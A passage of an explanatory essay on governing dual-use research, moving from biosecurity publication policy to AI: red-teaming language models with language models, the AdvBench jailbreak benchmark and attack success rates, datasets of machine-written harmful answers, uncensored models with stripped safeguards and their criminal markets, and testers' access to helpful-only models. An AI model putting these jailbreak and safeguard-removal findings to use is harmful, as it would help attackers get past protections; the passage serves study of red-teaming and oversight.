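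### The unilateralist's curse

These judgements are difficult, and many people in science make them separately. Suppose five laboratories make the same discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory considers the question honestly but has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish.

Each laboratory has a 0.9 chance of judging correctly, so the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and the chance that at least one will publish is 41%. With ten laboratories the chance that at least one will publish rises to 65%, and with twenty to 88%, even though each laboratory is as careful as before. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper. When any member of a group can act alone, the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic about acting, and that person is more likely than the others to have overestimated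 the benefits.

The remedy is for the five laboratories to agree to vote on publication and respect the result. At least three would then have to make the same mistake before a harmful paper came out, and the chance of that is less than 1%.

Giving every laboratory a veto would work much less well than a majority vote. Suppose that publishing a paper would do more good than harm, and that each of five laboratories independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting. If one objection can stop the paper, there is a 41% chance that the group will suppress something useful. A majority vote reduces that chance to below 1%.

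These figures hold only if the laboratories make their mistakes independently. Virologists who trained together, read the same journals and need publications for their careers may well share blind spots. If all five laboratories were always right or wrong together, the chance of a harmful publication would be 10% whether they voted or acted alone. A vote therefore helps more if some of the voters come from outside the field. The NSABB's members included a retired judge, a former Air Force general and company lawyers as well as microbiologists.

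The bird-flu case fits the model only partly, because both journals waited while the board deliberated, and two-thirds of the board eventually favoured publishing the more disputed paper. The curse better describes what can happen after one journal rejects a paper and its authors submit it to others until an editor accepts it. Imperiale raised this possibility at the National Academies workshop. Authors can also post their work on a preprint server, a website for papers that reviewers have not yet assessed, or pay a disreputable journal that prints nearly anything.

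### How journals acted

Few journals were ready for such decisions. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, Resnik and colleagues wrote to a random sample of 400 life-science journals, and 155 replied. About twelve of these (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use papers, and about nine had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without ever hearing the term, and another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant two methods of peer review.

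The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which publishes 16 journals, built one of the more thorough systems for screening manuscripts. Software searches each manuscript for worrying phrases and for the names of microbes and toxins on the government's list of dangerous agents, according to *Biorisk Management Case Study*. Staff also go through a set of questions about possible misuse. Referees could alert the editor to a paper that concerned them by ticking a box on their review form, according to *Science Editor*. After the H5N1 dispute, the society set up a committee of experts from different fields to discuss papers that these checks flag.

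By the time of the National Academies workshop, this committee had rejected no papers on biosafety or biosecurity grounds, though it had asked authors to make changes. Other journals have a similar record. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* reviews the best-known disputes, which concerned the 1918 virus, two kinds of bird flu and the synthesis of horsepox. In every case, the editors and their advisers eventually chose to publish. Imperiale and Casadevall report that editors usually ask for more information about safety precautions and often print an editorial on the work's scientific value.

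The reviews may still be useful. A changed paragraph may be all a paper needs, and some authors may leave out sensitive details because they know somebody will check. But a committee that has never refused a paper has given no evidence that it could recognise one it should refuse, or that it would be willing to refuse it.

Imperiale explained that "the publication stage is way too late". By then the scientists have done the experiment, several people know the result, and a career may depend on the paper. He added that most people who do such reviews do not really know what the concerns are. He and Casadevall have proposed a national board to advise journals. Richard Sever, who helps run two large preprint servers, told the workshop that his staff also screen for dangerous material but need a better way to know what to worry about. Like several other speakers, he wanted the assessment to begin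 with funders and researchers, long before anyone submits a paper.

### From the 2012 policy to the 2024 policy

The US government had reached the same conclusion in 2012, and its new rules were meant to identify risky projects before they produced a paper. The rules worked mostly through research funding, as the NIH guidelines had since 1976.

| Rule | What triggered it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
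| 2012 policy on dual-use research of concern | Federally funded work on any of 15 agents and toxins that could produce one of seven kinds of result | The funding agency |
| 2014 institutional policy | The same 15 agents and toxins | The research institution, before experiments began, working with the funder |
| 2014 funding pause | Gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS or MERS viruses | The White House, until new guidance was ready |
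| 2017 P3CO framework | Proposed work with "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" | The funder's parent department, before it awarded money |
| 2024 unified policy | Two categories of work, with a much longer list of agents | The institution and the funder, plus the parent department for the riskier category |

The government announced the first policy on 29 March 2012, the day the board met to reconsider the two papers. It told federal agencies to review new proposals and the projects they already funded, as Akst reported in *Risky Research Review*. A review of an existing project could find a problem after the crucial experiment had been done. The University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC)* explains that many people thought these reviews came too late. The 2014 policy therefore asked institutions to start their own reviews before experiments began.

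Both policies relied on a short list of microbes and toxins. A list is easy to apply, but it can miss an experiment whose danger comes from the method. Neither policy would have covered the Australian mousepox study, because mousepox was not on the list. Imperiale and Casadevall compare the approach to searching under a lamppost, and note that Zika became an international threat with little or no warning from experts. The board's definition is broader but harder to apply. It covers any research that people can "reasonably" expect others to misuse, and most scientists and editors are not equipped to make that prediction.

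Concern about laboratory accidents, more than terrorism, led to the pause of October 2014. That summer, federal laboratories had mistakenly shipped live anthrax and a dangerous influenza strain, and staff had found forgotten samples of smallpox. New gain-of-function papers appeared at about the same time. The White House stopped new funding for such work on the three kinds of virus while the NSABB prepared recommendations. Experts disagreed about how likely a laboratory was to start a pandemic. Some calculated that a serious accident was likely in the near future, while Fouchier put the probability close to zero.

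The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework. The department would now review the riskiest proposals before NIH, one of its agencies, could fund them. This moved the main point of control from publication to funding, and a rejected project would produce no results to argue about publishing. However, neither the pause nor the framework applied to work that other countries or private sponsors funded.

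Few projects went through these reviews. Atanda and colleagues blame slow and opaque procedures, and note that the NSABB acknowledged that the policies covered only a small fraction of the relevant work. In February 2022, the government asked the board to re-examine both sets of rules, as Lowen, Casadevall and colleagues recount in *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined* (2023). In March 2023, the board recommended a wider scope, consistent definitions, and clearer and faster guidance.

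The unified policy of May 2024 was meant to replace all the earlier ones, but an executive order rescinded it in May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect. The policy divided risky research into two categories. A project fell into Category 1, dual-use research of concern, if it used a listed agent, the researchers could reasonably expect one of nine results, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or evades a vaccine, and the institution or funder judged that someone could misuse the work with little or no modification. The list of agents now included all 68 agents and toxins that the government already regulated, every microbe in NIH's risk group 4, and some in group 3, according to the Congressional Research Service.

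Category 2 covered pathogens that could spread widely and uncontrollably among people and that an experiment might make more dangerous. A proposal to repeat Fouchier's work would very probably have fallen into this category, and the funder's parent department would also have had to weigh its risks and benefits. Collecting a dangerous virus from nature did not by itself count as creating an enhanced pathogen. The microbiologist's work with glowing *Salmonella* would have fallen into neither category, because the bacterium was not on the list and the change did not make it more harmful.

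Gillum and colleagues brought together biosafety staff, who supported the policy's aims but expected to struggle with it. Funding agencies had not explained what an inspection would involve or what a plan to reduce risks should contain, and institutions would receive no extra money for the work.

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) offered only voluntary guidance for research that uses computer models, even though such research can produce hazardous information without anyone handling a microbe.

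## 2019 to 2026: how uncensored models came to write safety tests

When the US government issued its voluntary guidance on computer-based biology in 2024, AI researchers had been arguing for five years about what to release. They had no equivalent of the NSABB to review papers before publication, so whoever had built a model or agreed to host it made each decision.

### Three disputes over release

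In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest version. The company worried that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released a bigger version in May and the two biggest later, partly because it had found "minimal evidence of misuse so far", according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). OpenAI and outside partners studied possible harms during the nine-month process.

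Releasing a model in stages gives people time to examine it, but only until the last version is out. A leak can end that period early. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service in 2022 before releasing the weights, and somebody leaked them 12 days later. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who should get early access. Such a board could protect auditors, who may hesitate to publish unflattering results if they depend on the developer for access.

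A dispute over chemistry began at a Swiss conference in 2021. The organisers had invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for drugs, and Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues considered how somebody might misuse their software. It normally gives lower scores to molecules it predicts will be toxic. They made it favour those molecules instead, and it proposed about 40,000 in under six hours, according to *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024). *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* reports that the list included the nerve agent VX and thousands of similar structures that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

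The team published a commentary in 2022 but withheld operational details. Because nobody had made or tested any of the molecules, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* treats the work as evidence of how easily someone could redirect such software, not of how poisonous its suggestions are. In Bostrom's terms, the team limited the data hazard and published the idea hazard as a warning. The researchers also briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Chaudhry and Klein, who work for an advocacy group, later cited the experiment when they urged the government to extend its dual-use research policies to AI.

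The third dispute centred on a model called GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, made it by training an existing open-weight model on posts from a board of the web forum 4chan where racist and misogynist messages are common. Bots running the model posed as people and wrote more than 30,000 posts on the board in a few days. In June 2022 Kilcher described the experiment in a video and put the model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

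An argument followed on the model's page. KCramer, in *Decision to Post*, accepted that someone might train such a model but could not see why Kilcher had let it post unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, replied that no ethics board would have approved the experiment. She proposed the system that medical researchers use for sensitive data, in which applicants describe their project and sign an agreement before they get access. Kilcher asked for a concrete harm that people could not already cause with GPT-2 or a list of swear words. The Gradient (2022), an online magazine, answered this argument from marginal risk by pointing out that a ready-made model saves a harasser several steps.

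Hugging Face's chief executive said the company had debated removing GPT-4chan but kept it because the model's page warned about its faults. The company had also switched off the feature that let visitors try the model in a browser. He thought the model could help researchers, but admitted that the company was "just scratching the surface when it comes to ethics reviews". Within days Hugging Face released a way to restrict access to models, applied it to GPT-4chan, and soon afterwards disabled downloads of the model. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and some had posted copies elsewhere.

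The Gradient agreed that GPT-4chan could have helped researchers build detectors of hate speech. Several teams had already trained models to write hate speech for this purpose, but had not released the models. Kilcher could have asked researchers to email him for a copy, as he did with the records of his bots' conversations.

### One language model tests another

A few months before GPT-4chan, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposed using a language model to write safety tests. People had usually written such tests by hand, which was slow and expensive. The researchers had a language model write questions for a chatbot at the AI company DeepMind, then used a *classifier*, a model that sorts text into categories, to flag the chatbot's offensive replies.

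The question-writer and the chatbot were the same model, Gopher, with different instructions. Gopher had learned to continue text from the internet and other sources. Given a simple request for a list of questions to ask someone, it wrote half a million different ones. The classifier flagged the chatbot's replies to 3.7% of them, a total of 18,444 failures.

The researchers then trained the question-writer by rewarding it whenever the chatbot's reply was offensive. The most aggressive version of this training raised the failure rate to over 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the same word because the model kept reusing one hypothetical situation that worked. A milder version produced questions about as varied and as hard for the chatbot as those paid people wrote for an earlier dataset.

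People and the model found different failures. About 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the model's first half-million questions and at most 19% after the reward training. Many of the model's questions were innocent but still drew offensive replies, which is a more worrying fault in a public product. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of test complement each other.

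They also described two ways the method can miss harmful replies. A model that seldom writes about some group of people will seldom test how the chatbot treats them. If the classifier does not recognise a type of abuse, it will pass replies that contain it. Generating hundreds of thousands of questions reduces the first problem but not the second.

Nobody needed an uncensored model at this stage, because most of the questions were not requests for anything harmful. The method also spread beyond large companies. Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023) rebuilt it at New York University with smaller, publicly available models and produced their own collection of test questions, as described in *No Offense Taken*.

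### AdvBench

By 2023 developers were training chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and researchers wanted to know how easily an attacker could overcome the refusals. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) devised an automated jailbreaking method. To measure how well it worked, they built AdvBench, a list of things that chatbots normally decline to write.

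AdvBench has two parts. The first is a set of 500 "harmful strings", short statements such as threats, abuse and misinformation. An attack succeeds only if the target model reproduces a string exactly. The second is a set of 500 "harmful behaviours", instructions to do something harmful. An attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply.

The researchers wrote 100 strings and 50 instructions themselves. They then repeatedly showed an uncensored model five of these examples, picked at random, and asked it for ten more of the same kind. The appendix gives no reason for choosing an uncensored model. A safeguarded one could perhaps have written many of the instructions, since the Polish team's commercial model later wrote prompts about crime. The threats and abuse would probably have been harder to get, because they are themselves harmful text.

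The attack worked well against some commercial chatbots. With several attempts per instruction, it got GPT-3.5 to comply with about 87% of 388 test instructions, but Claude 2 complied with only about 2%. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the results before publishing, then released their code and both parts of AdvBench on GitHub.

They defended full disclosure by arguing that the technique was simple, that similar ones had already appeared and that any dedicated team would eventually find it. Handmade jailbreaks were already widespread, so they judged the added harm small "for the time being" and expected it to grow as people gave language models more to do. This is a reasonable argument about marginal risk, but it applies only to the attack, and they did not make a separate case for releasing the machine-written text.

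That text probably needed less defence, because the strings average 16 *tokens* (the words and pieces of words that a model reads), which leaves little room for working instructions. The commercial chatbots' answers to the attacks were potentially more useful to a criminal. The researchers cut detailed dangerous instructions from one figure showing such answers, but they printed full transcripts of a few other examples in an appendix.

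### From harmful requests to harmful answers

AdvBench mainly supplied requests and short statements. Developers of filters also needed full answers, and safeguarded models were becoming less willing to write them.

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at the chip company NVIDIA to make training data for filters. The team took prompts from four existing collections and had an early open-weight model answer them. The model's licence allowed commercial use, a requirement that excluded many other models. It also complied with many of the harmful prompts, whereas the team noted that the best current models "do not easily engage with harmful user queries". The model had not been altered to remove refusals, so it was weakly safeguarded rather than uncensored.

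The old model complied so often that the data contained too few refusals for a filter to learn what a safe answer looks like. So the team told a newer model to decline harmful prompts in various ways, such as by explaining the consequences or offering other help, and added 5,200 of these refusals. The finished dataset has 34,248 items, about half of them prompts alone and half prompts with answers.

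Twelve annotators labelled the material, giving each item they saw at least three labels, and auditors checked 10 to 15% of each batch. The annotators agreed about 74% of the time. They labelled whole conversations, and a conversation can be unsafe because of the prompt even if the answer is a refusal. In those cases, three language models voted on whether the answer itself was harmful.

*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests the automated graders that decide whether an answer is harmful. The researchers gathered more than 22,000 harmful prompts from six sources, including AdvBench, and selected a varied subset. For each prompt they collected a reference answer, four harmful answers and eight harmless ones. A good grader should score all four harmful answers above all eight harmless ones.

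One source already had harmful answers rated by people, which the team used as references. For the other prompts, they followed Zou and colleagues in using an uncensored model to write the references. Uncensored models also wrote two of the four harmful answers for each prompt, and ordinary models wrote the other two under jailbreak attacks. The harmless answers included refusals, replies to unrelated questions, and empty promises to help.

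The table compares what Zou and colleagues, Ghosh and colleagues and Yang and colleagues report about the three datasets.

| | AdvBench | Aegis 2.0 | HarmMetric Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating model | An uncensored model, working from the researchers' examples | A weakly safeguarded model for most answers; a newer model for 5,200 refusals | Uncensored models for most kinds of harmful text; jailbroken ordinary models for two answers per prompt |
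| Human checking | The appendix on construction mentions no check of the generated items | Twelve annotators labelled conversations; nobody checked whether the generated answers were coherent | People reviewed all the harmful answers; the dataset section does not give their number or expertise |
| Ethics review | The ethics section mentions no review board | An appendix discusses ethical considerations | The dataset section mentions none |
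| Access | Public on GitHub; the appendix mentions no conditions | Planned open release, with commercial use allowed | Public on GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Redaction | Some dangerous detail cut from a figure; none mentioned for the dataset | The dataset section mentions none | The dataset section mentions none |

A team may have consulted an ethics board without mentioning it. But university ethics boards usually exist to protect people who take part in research, so they would have had little reason to review these files. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues got such a board's approval to interview the 22 practitioners about their work, whereas a file of machine-written answers has no participants apart from any annotators who have to read it. A board could find nothing wrong with how a team treated its annotators and never ask what a stranger might do with the data, just as a biosafety committee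 could properly approve the mousepox experiment.

Ghosh and colleagues checked that their labels were accurate, and Yang and colleagues checked that their harmful answers really were harmful. Neither check covered whether the answers were safe to publish, though a reviewer who confirms that an answer would help a criminal has also found a reason to restrict it. Other teams have since withheld or filtered hazardous test data.

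### How AdvBench became a standard

Researchers kept using AdvBench long after the models it first tested were obsolete. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that AdvBench was the dataset they reused most. Wan and colleagues worked with 520 harmful behaviours from AdvBench, although Zou and colleagues had described it as containing 500.

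The interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues help explain the reuse. Ten of the 22 practitioners had used existing datasets and twelve had made their own. Some who reused data said little else was available when they started. Others wanted to compare their results fairly with earlier papers, which is difficult if every team writes its own prompts. Two had used AdvBench, one to test attacks that insert instructions and the other to develop a jailbreak.

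Reuse also passes on the dataset's faults. One practitioner complained that many AdvBench prompts differed only superficially, probably because one model was asked for hundreds of variations on 50 examples. Another practitioner found the same problem in another dataset, where more than 100 harmful actions were mostly rewordings of the same few. If a chatbot refuses twenty versions of one request, a tester may record twenty passes but will have learned little after the first.

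Definitions of harm spread in the same way. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that practitioners who took prompts from an existing collection rarely challenged its categories. But one removed 100 prompts about copyright from a well-known benchmark because he disagreed with its labels, and another mostly chose prompts about illegal activity because he thought fake celebrity news was less serious.

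These interviews are better evidence of why people make such choices than of how common the choices are, because the researchers first approached the makers and users of popular datasets. Of the 22 people interviewed, 15 were doctoral students and only three worked in industry. A broader review by Wan and colleagues found a similar pattern. Of the 76 papers it covered, only five developed their own definition of harm, 23 gave no definition, and 18 let the grading model decide what counted as harmful. The review omits most company reports and preprints, where practice may differ.

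### The same answers, graded eight ways

Wan and colleagues also measured how much the choice of grader matters. They used two kinds of attack on two of Meta's older chat models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, with all 520 AdvBench behaviours, which produced 2,080 answers. Eight automated graders, typical of those used in the papers they had reviewed, then judged the same answers.

One of the researchers labelled the 1,040 answers to the attack that Zou and colleagues had invented. She counted success rates of 4.2% on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3, a difference too small to mean much. The automated graders' labels gave success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. One grader's labels made Llama 2 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3, and another's showed the reverse. A team that used either grader alone could have published a misleading comparison of the two models.

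The graders agreed on most answers, mainly because most attacks had plainly failed. All eight rejected 918 answers and accepted ten. They were least reliable on the answers that determined the result, since the remaining 112, on which they split, contained 39 of the 48 successes that the researcher had labelled.

Some of the disagreement came from mistakes, such as a moderation tool flagging many refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Other disagreements reflected different ideas of success. One grader only checked for refusal phrases, so it counted an obvious joke as a successful attack. Another required an unmistakable example of what the prompt had requested. Wan and colleagues distinguish between *instruction compliance*, whether the model did what it was told, and *harmful consequence*, whether the result could hurt anyone.

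Their own labels combined the two. An answer to a request about weapons or hacking counted as a success if it gave steps, even if the steps would not work. A fake news story had to be plausible enough to do harm. Even this written rule was hard to apply, because the one person who did the labelling could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. Wan and colleagues present the labels as a reference point rather than the truth.

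They recommend that researchers state which kind of success they mean, check the grader against a small set of human labels, and report the grader's instructions, version and cut-off score. They also suggest comparing models with more than one grader. None of these steps requires generating new harmful text. Wan and colleagues nevertheless planned to release the answers they had collected so that others could check the work, limiting them to research use and adding a content warning.

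### Whether harmful material makes a better test

A test is *valid* if it measures what its users think it measures. Machine-written harmful text could improve validity by covering cases that people would not think of or that rarely appear in public data. It could also reduce validity if the text is repetitive, unrealistic or wrongly labelled. The evidence so far is mixed, and it differs between requests and answers.

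The case for using an uncensored model to write requests is fairly weak. Perez and colleagues showed that ordinary questions can expose serious faults, and that a model can write huge numbers of them without producing much offensive text. An uncensored model can write blunter requests, but a request does not have to be extreme to test whether a chatbot refuses. One practical advantage is that a team with its own uncensored model does not risk having a provider cut off its access. A practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that OpenAI had done this to his laboratory because its red-teaming study generated and evaluated harmful content.

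The case is stronger for answers, since a filter that has only seen refusals can hardly learn to recognise compliance. A filter that Ghosh and colleagues trained on Aegis 2.0 did better than one Meta had built from the same base model. This shows that the dataset as a whole was useful, but not how much the harmful answers contributed. They also reported that adding the refusals noticeably improved the filter, so some of the benefit came from text that nobody would need to restrict.

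Yang and colleagues provide a better test of what harmful answers add. Language-model graders did poorly on some of these answers, especially those in which the target first refused and then complied, or presented dangerous content as a lesson in what not to do. Finding this weakness required harmful text. But one of the team's most striking results needed only harmless text. A widely used grader gave empty promises to help an average harmfulness score of 0.961 out of 1, even though it was instructed to treat such replies as safe.

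The study also found that two older measures, which count how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, outperformed every language-model grader. The better one scored 0.823 out of 1, and the best language-model grader scored 0.750. This advantage may come partly from the data, because uncensored models wrote many of the references and half of the harmful answers, and such models may phrase things similarly. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because a measure got full credit for a prompt only if all four harmful answers outscored the harmless ones, and two of the four came from jailbroken ordinary models.

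The definition of harm determines how dangerous the test material has to be. Suppose a company wants to check whether a grader recognises instructions for picking a lock. If the grader is meant to flag any attempt to comply, the test can use instructions with the steps in the wrong order. Wan and colleagues' rule for weapons and hacking would count such an answer as a success. Yang and colleagues instead count an answer as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant and useful, so their test would need instructions that could open the lock. Their definition is closer to what people fear, but a dataset that meets it is more dangerous to publish.

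This matters much more for poisons than for locks. It also makes accuracy hard to check, because somebody has to know whether the instructions would work. Yang and colleagues report a "rigorous human review" of their harmful answers, but a reviewer without the right training may accept a fluent answer that a chemist would reject. The dataset might then contain useless answers labelled as dangerous, which would teach graders to react to alarming language. But if the reviewers are experts, the dataset may become a reliable collection of working methods.

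Human-written material avoids some of these problems. One practitioner who used both kinds considered it more subtle than machine-written text, and those who collected real conversations valued the variety of people's attempts to get round safeguards. Real conversations also run over several turns, whereas 19 of the 22 practitioners tested only single requests. A list of blunt one-line instructions cannot reproduce the way a user may hide their purpose and approach it gradually.

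But people are slow and expensive, and what they write isn't necessarily representative. A dozen volunteers from one university may share the same ideas about what an attacker would try. People who know the subject can also write material as hazardous as a model's, and real conversations raise privacy questions. Perez and colleagues found that people and models expose different failures, which supports combining the two sources, at least for offensive language.

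Milder material is also limited, because success on an easy case may not carry over to a hard one. A filter that blocks insults may miss a calm, technical explanation of how to hurt someone, because the two texts have almost nothing in common. Faulty instructions for opening a lock are a better substitute, since they keep the tone and structure of a real answer but don't work.

A team could check whether deliberately flawed answers are a good enough substitute for working ones by building a version of a test with each kind, on a low-risk subject, and running the same filters on both. If the filters ranked in the same order on both versions, the team would have some grounds for using only flawed answers on more dangerous subjects. If the rankings differed, the team would know that accuracy mattered and could justify creating a small, restricted set of working answers.

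## 2023 to 2026: who can obtain a model without safeguards

Restricting a set of working answers protects people only if outsiders cannot easily produce the same answers. Anyone with a good gaming computer can now run a model that will at least try to write them, so any rule about which models a red team may hold has to account for what everyone else can already get.

### A census of uncensored models

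The number of uncensored models began to climb in mid-2023, after Meta released Llama 2, and rose fastest in the second half of 2024. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, published in October 2025, tried to count them. The author searched model names, tags and descriptions on the model-hosting site Hugging Face for 18 terms, such as "uncensored", "unsafe" and "roleplay". Removing image generators and other unrelated systems left 8,608 repositories, each normally holding one model. They came from 1,303 accounts and made up about 0.4% of the models on the site in September 2025.

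A keyword search identifies models by their labels. It misses altered models with innocent names, and it may include storytelling models that are tagged "roleplay" but still refuse dangerous requests. It also counts some models more than once, because people often upload compressed copies that run on cheaper computers. The true number of uncensored models could therefore be higher or lower than 8,608.

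The average compliance rates of 80.0% for modified models and 19.2% for unmodified ones come from a much smaller test. The author gave 50 unsafe requests, on subjects such as fraud and disinformation, to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones, and counted both partial and full compliance. One poorly safeguarded model raised the unmodified average by complying with 39% of requests, while the other four complied with 18% or less. Size made no consistent difference, and some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion.

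The author favoured large and recent models from each of the main families rather than choosing the 20 models at random, so the 80.0% figure represents prominent uncensored models better than obscure ones. The grading looks sound on whether a model complied, because the automated grader agreed with the author's own labels on 99.7% of 300 answers. But a fully compliant answer can still be wrong. Only about 3% of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense, so the models still wrote coherently, but this does not show that a criminal could have used what they wrote.

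The 8,608 repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads, more than the 38.4 million for one popular ordinary model. Five accounts supplied 60.6% of these downloads and twenty supplied 85.8%. Most providers appear to be individuals or small groups.

Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, because Hugging Face counts each time a computer fetches the files and does not publish how many different people did so. A student who rents a fresh cloud computer every morning may download the same model twenty times in a month, while somebody else can download it once and put it behind a website with thousands of visitors. The counts also omit copies on other sites, and 837 of the repositories had no download figures.

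Despite this concentration, closing a few Hugging Face accounts would mainly deter casual users, as any takedown would, because anyone with some technical skill can make a new uncensored model. The census cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200.

### Criminal use and commercial supply

Criminals know about these models. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for uncensored models by tracing what they were built from or trained on, instead of by keyword. A model built from an uncensored one, or trained on a collection of harmful text, is probably uncensored too, whatever its description says. Starting with 1,218 known examples, the researchers' software identified 11,598 models on Hugging Face as uncensored. They tested a random sample of 84, and all of them were uncensored.

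This total covers more kinds of model than the census did, so it doesn't update the earlier count. The census covered only models that somebody had modified, while Lin and colleagues counted any model without working safeguards, including *base models*, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to refuse requests. Their most downloaded example, with more than 19 million downloads, is a base model.

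The researchers then looked for products that used the models. They found 52 web applications through directories of AI tools and another 229 open-source applications on GitHub. One web service reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. On three underground forums, the team found 32 relevant listings, mostly about erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for the chatbots that criminals sell to each other.

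This is good evidence that a market exists and that people with criminal aims take part in it. It is weaker evidence of harm, because a forum listing does not show that anybody carried out an attack or that the model made one easier. The study also counts erotic role-play and storytelling as cybercrime. Some of the material involved children, and producing it can be a serious offence, but much adult fiction is legal. The figures date from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how large the market is now.

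In 2026, large developers also offered less guarded models to approved customers. Anthropic launched the latest of these, Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September for organisations in its security programme, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

People who cannot get approval can turn to open-weight models. In September 2026, Scale AI gave six models 1,849 human-written requests for help with cyberattacks, which used 20 tactics to win the model's cooperation. An automated judge recorded a violation if an answer was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the worst performer, an open-weight model, produced a violation 44% of the time. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

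Scale sells this kind of testing, so it benefits when customers see large differences between models. It does not name the six models, which makes the result hard to check. It also does not describe the open-weight model as uncensored, so the 44% may be the result for the model as its developer released it. If so, some people who want help with an attack may not need an uncensored model. However, the judge did not run the code, and Scale advises developers to have cyber experts decide whether what a model builds is dangerous.

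### Who gets to test a helpful-only model

A developer that lets outsiders test a helpful-only model normally keeps the weights on its own servers. Testers query the model over the internet, and the developer can end their access at any time. *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, records what eight companies had disclosed about such arrangements. The table shows the least restricted access that each company reported giving to any outside tester.

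| Company and model | Least restricted access reported | Longest period for one tester |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | Two to three weeks |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | More than five weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | Not given |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Preview version with safety filters switched off | Three to five weeks |
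| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Versions from before release | Not given |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | No outside testing mentioned | Not given |

Much of this comes from the companies' own answers to a survey. It had a single category for "helpful-only or base model", so the answers don't show which of the two testers received. The difference matters because a base model may not refuse, but it is also bad at following instructions, so a tester who used one could underestimate what the finished model would do for a criminal. Google and xAI did not name their testers, so outsiders cannot ask the testers what they received.

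System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, leave similar gaps. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, mentions helpful-only versions but not who else had access to them or for how long. Readers need that information to judge whether independent testers can check the results.

Government testers appear to have gained better access since Bowen and colleagues examined the question in 2025. The trade news site ExecutiveGov reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and that NIST said developers frequently gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards. Google, Microsoft and xAI had just agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking part, so every major American developer was now covered, according to Tom's Hardware.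 However, NIST said only "frequently", without giving a number, and the agreements are voluntary.

Developers can withdraw access that they grant voluntarily, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found. When Anthropic judged the original Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release, AISI was the only non-American body allowed to assess its safety, according to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank. AISI published a warning about the model's hacking abilities within a week. Anthropic then declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although it gave similar American organisations access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that the decision caused concern within the British government. A university laboratory can hardly plan a three-year project around voluntary access if even a government institute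 with a record of useful work can lose it between versions.

### What the European code requires

The European Union has tried to make access depend less on goodwill. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on testing.

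In that chapter, when a company assesses the risk of large-scale harm, "model" covers both the most advanced versions of the model and the matching versions with "limited or no" safety mitigations. If a company's chatbot refuses every request to break into a bank's computers, but the helpful-only version can write a working attack, the company cannot test the chatbot alone and conclude that the model poses no such risk.

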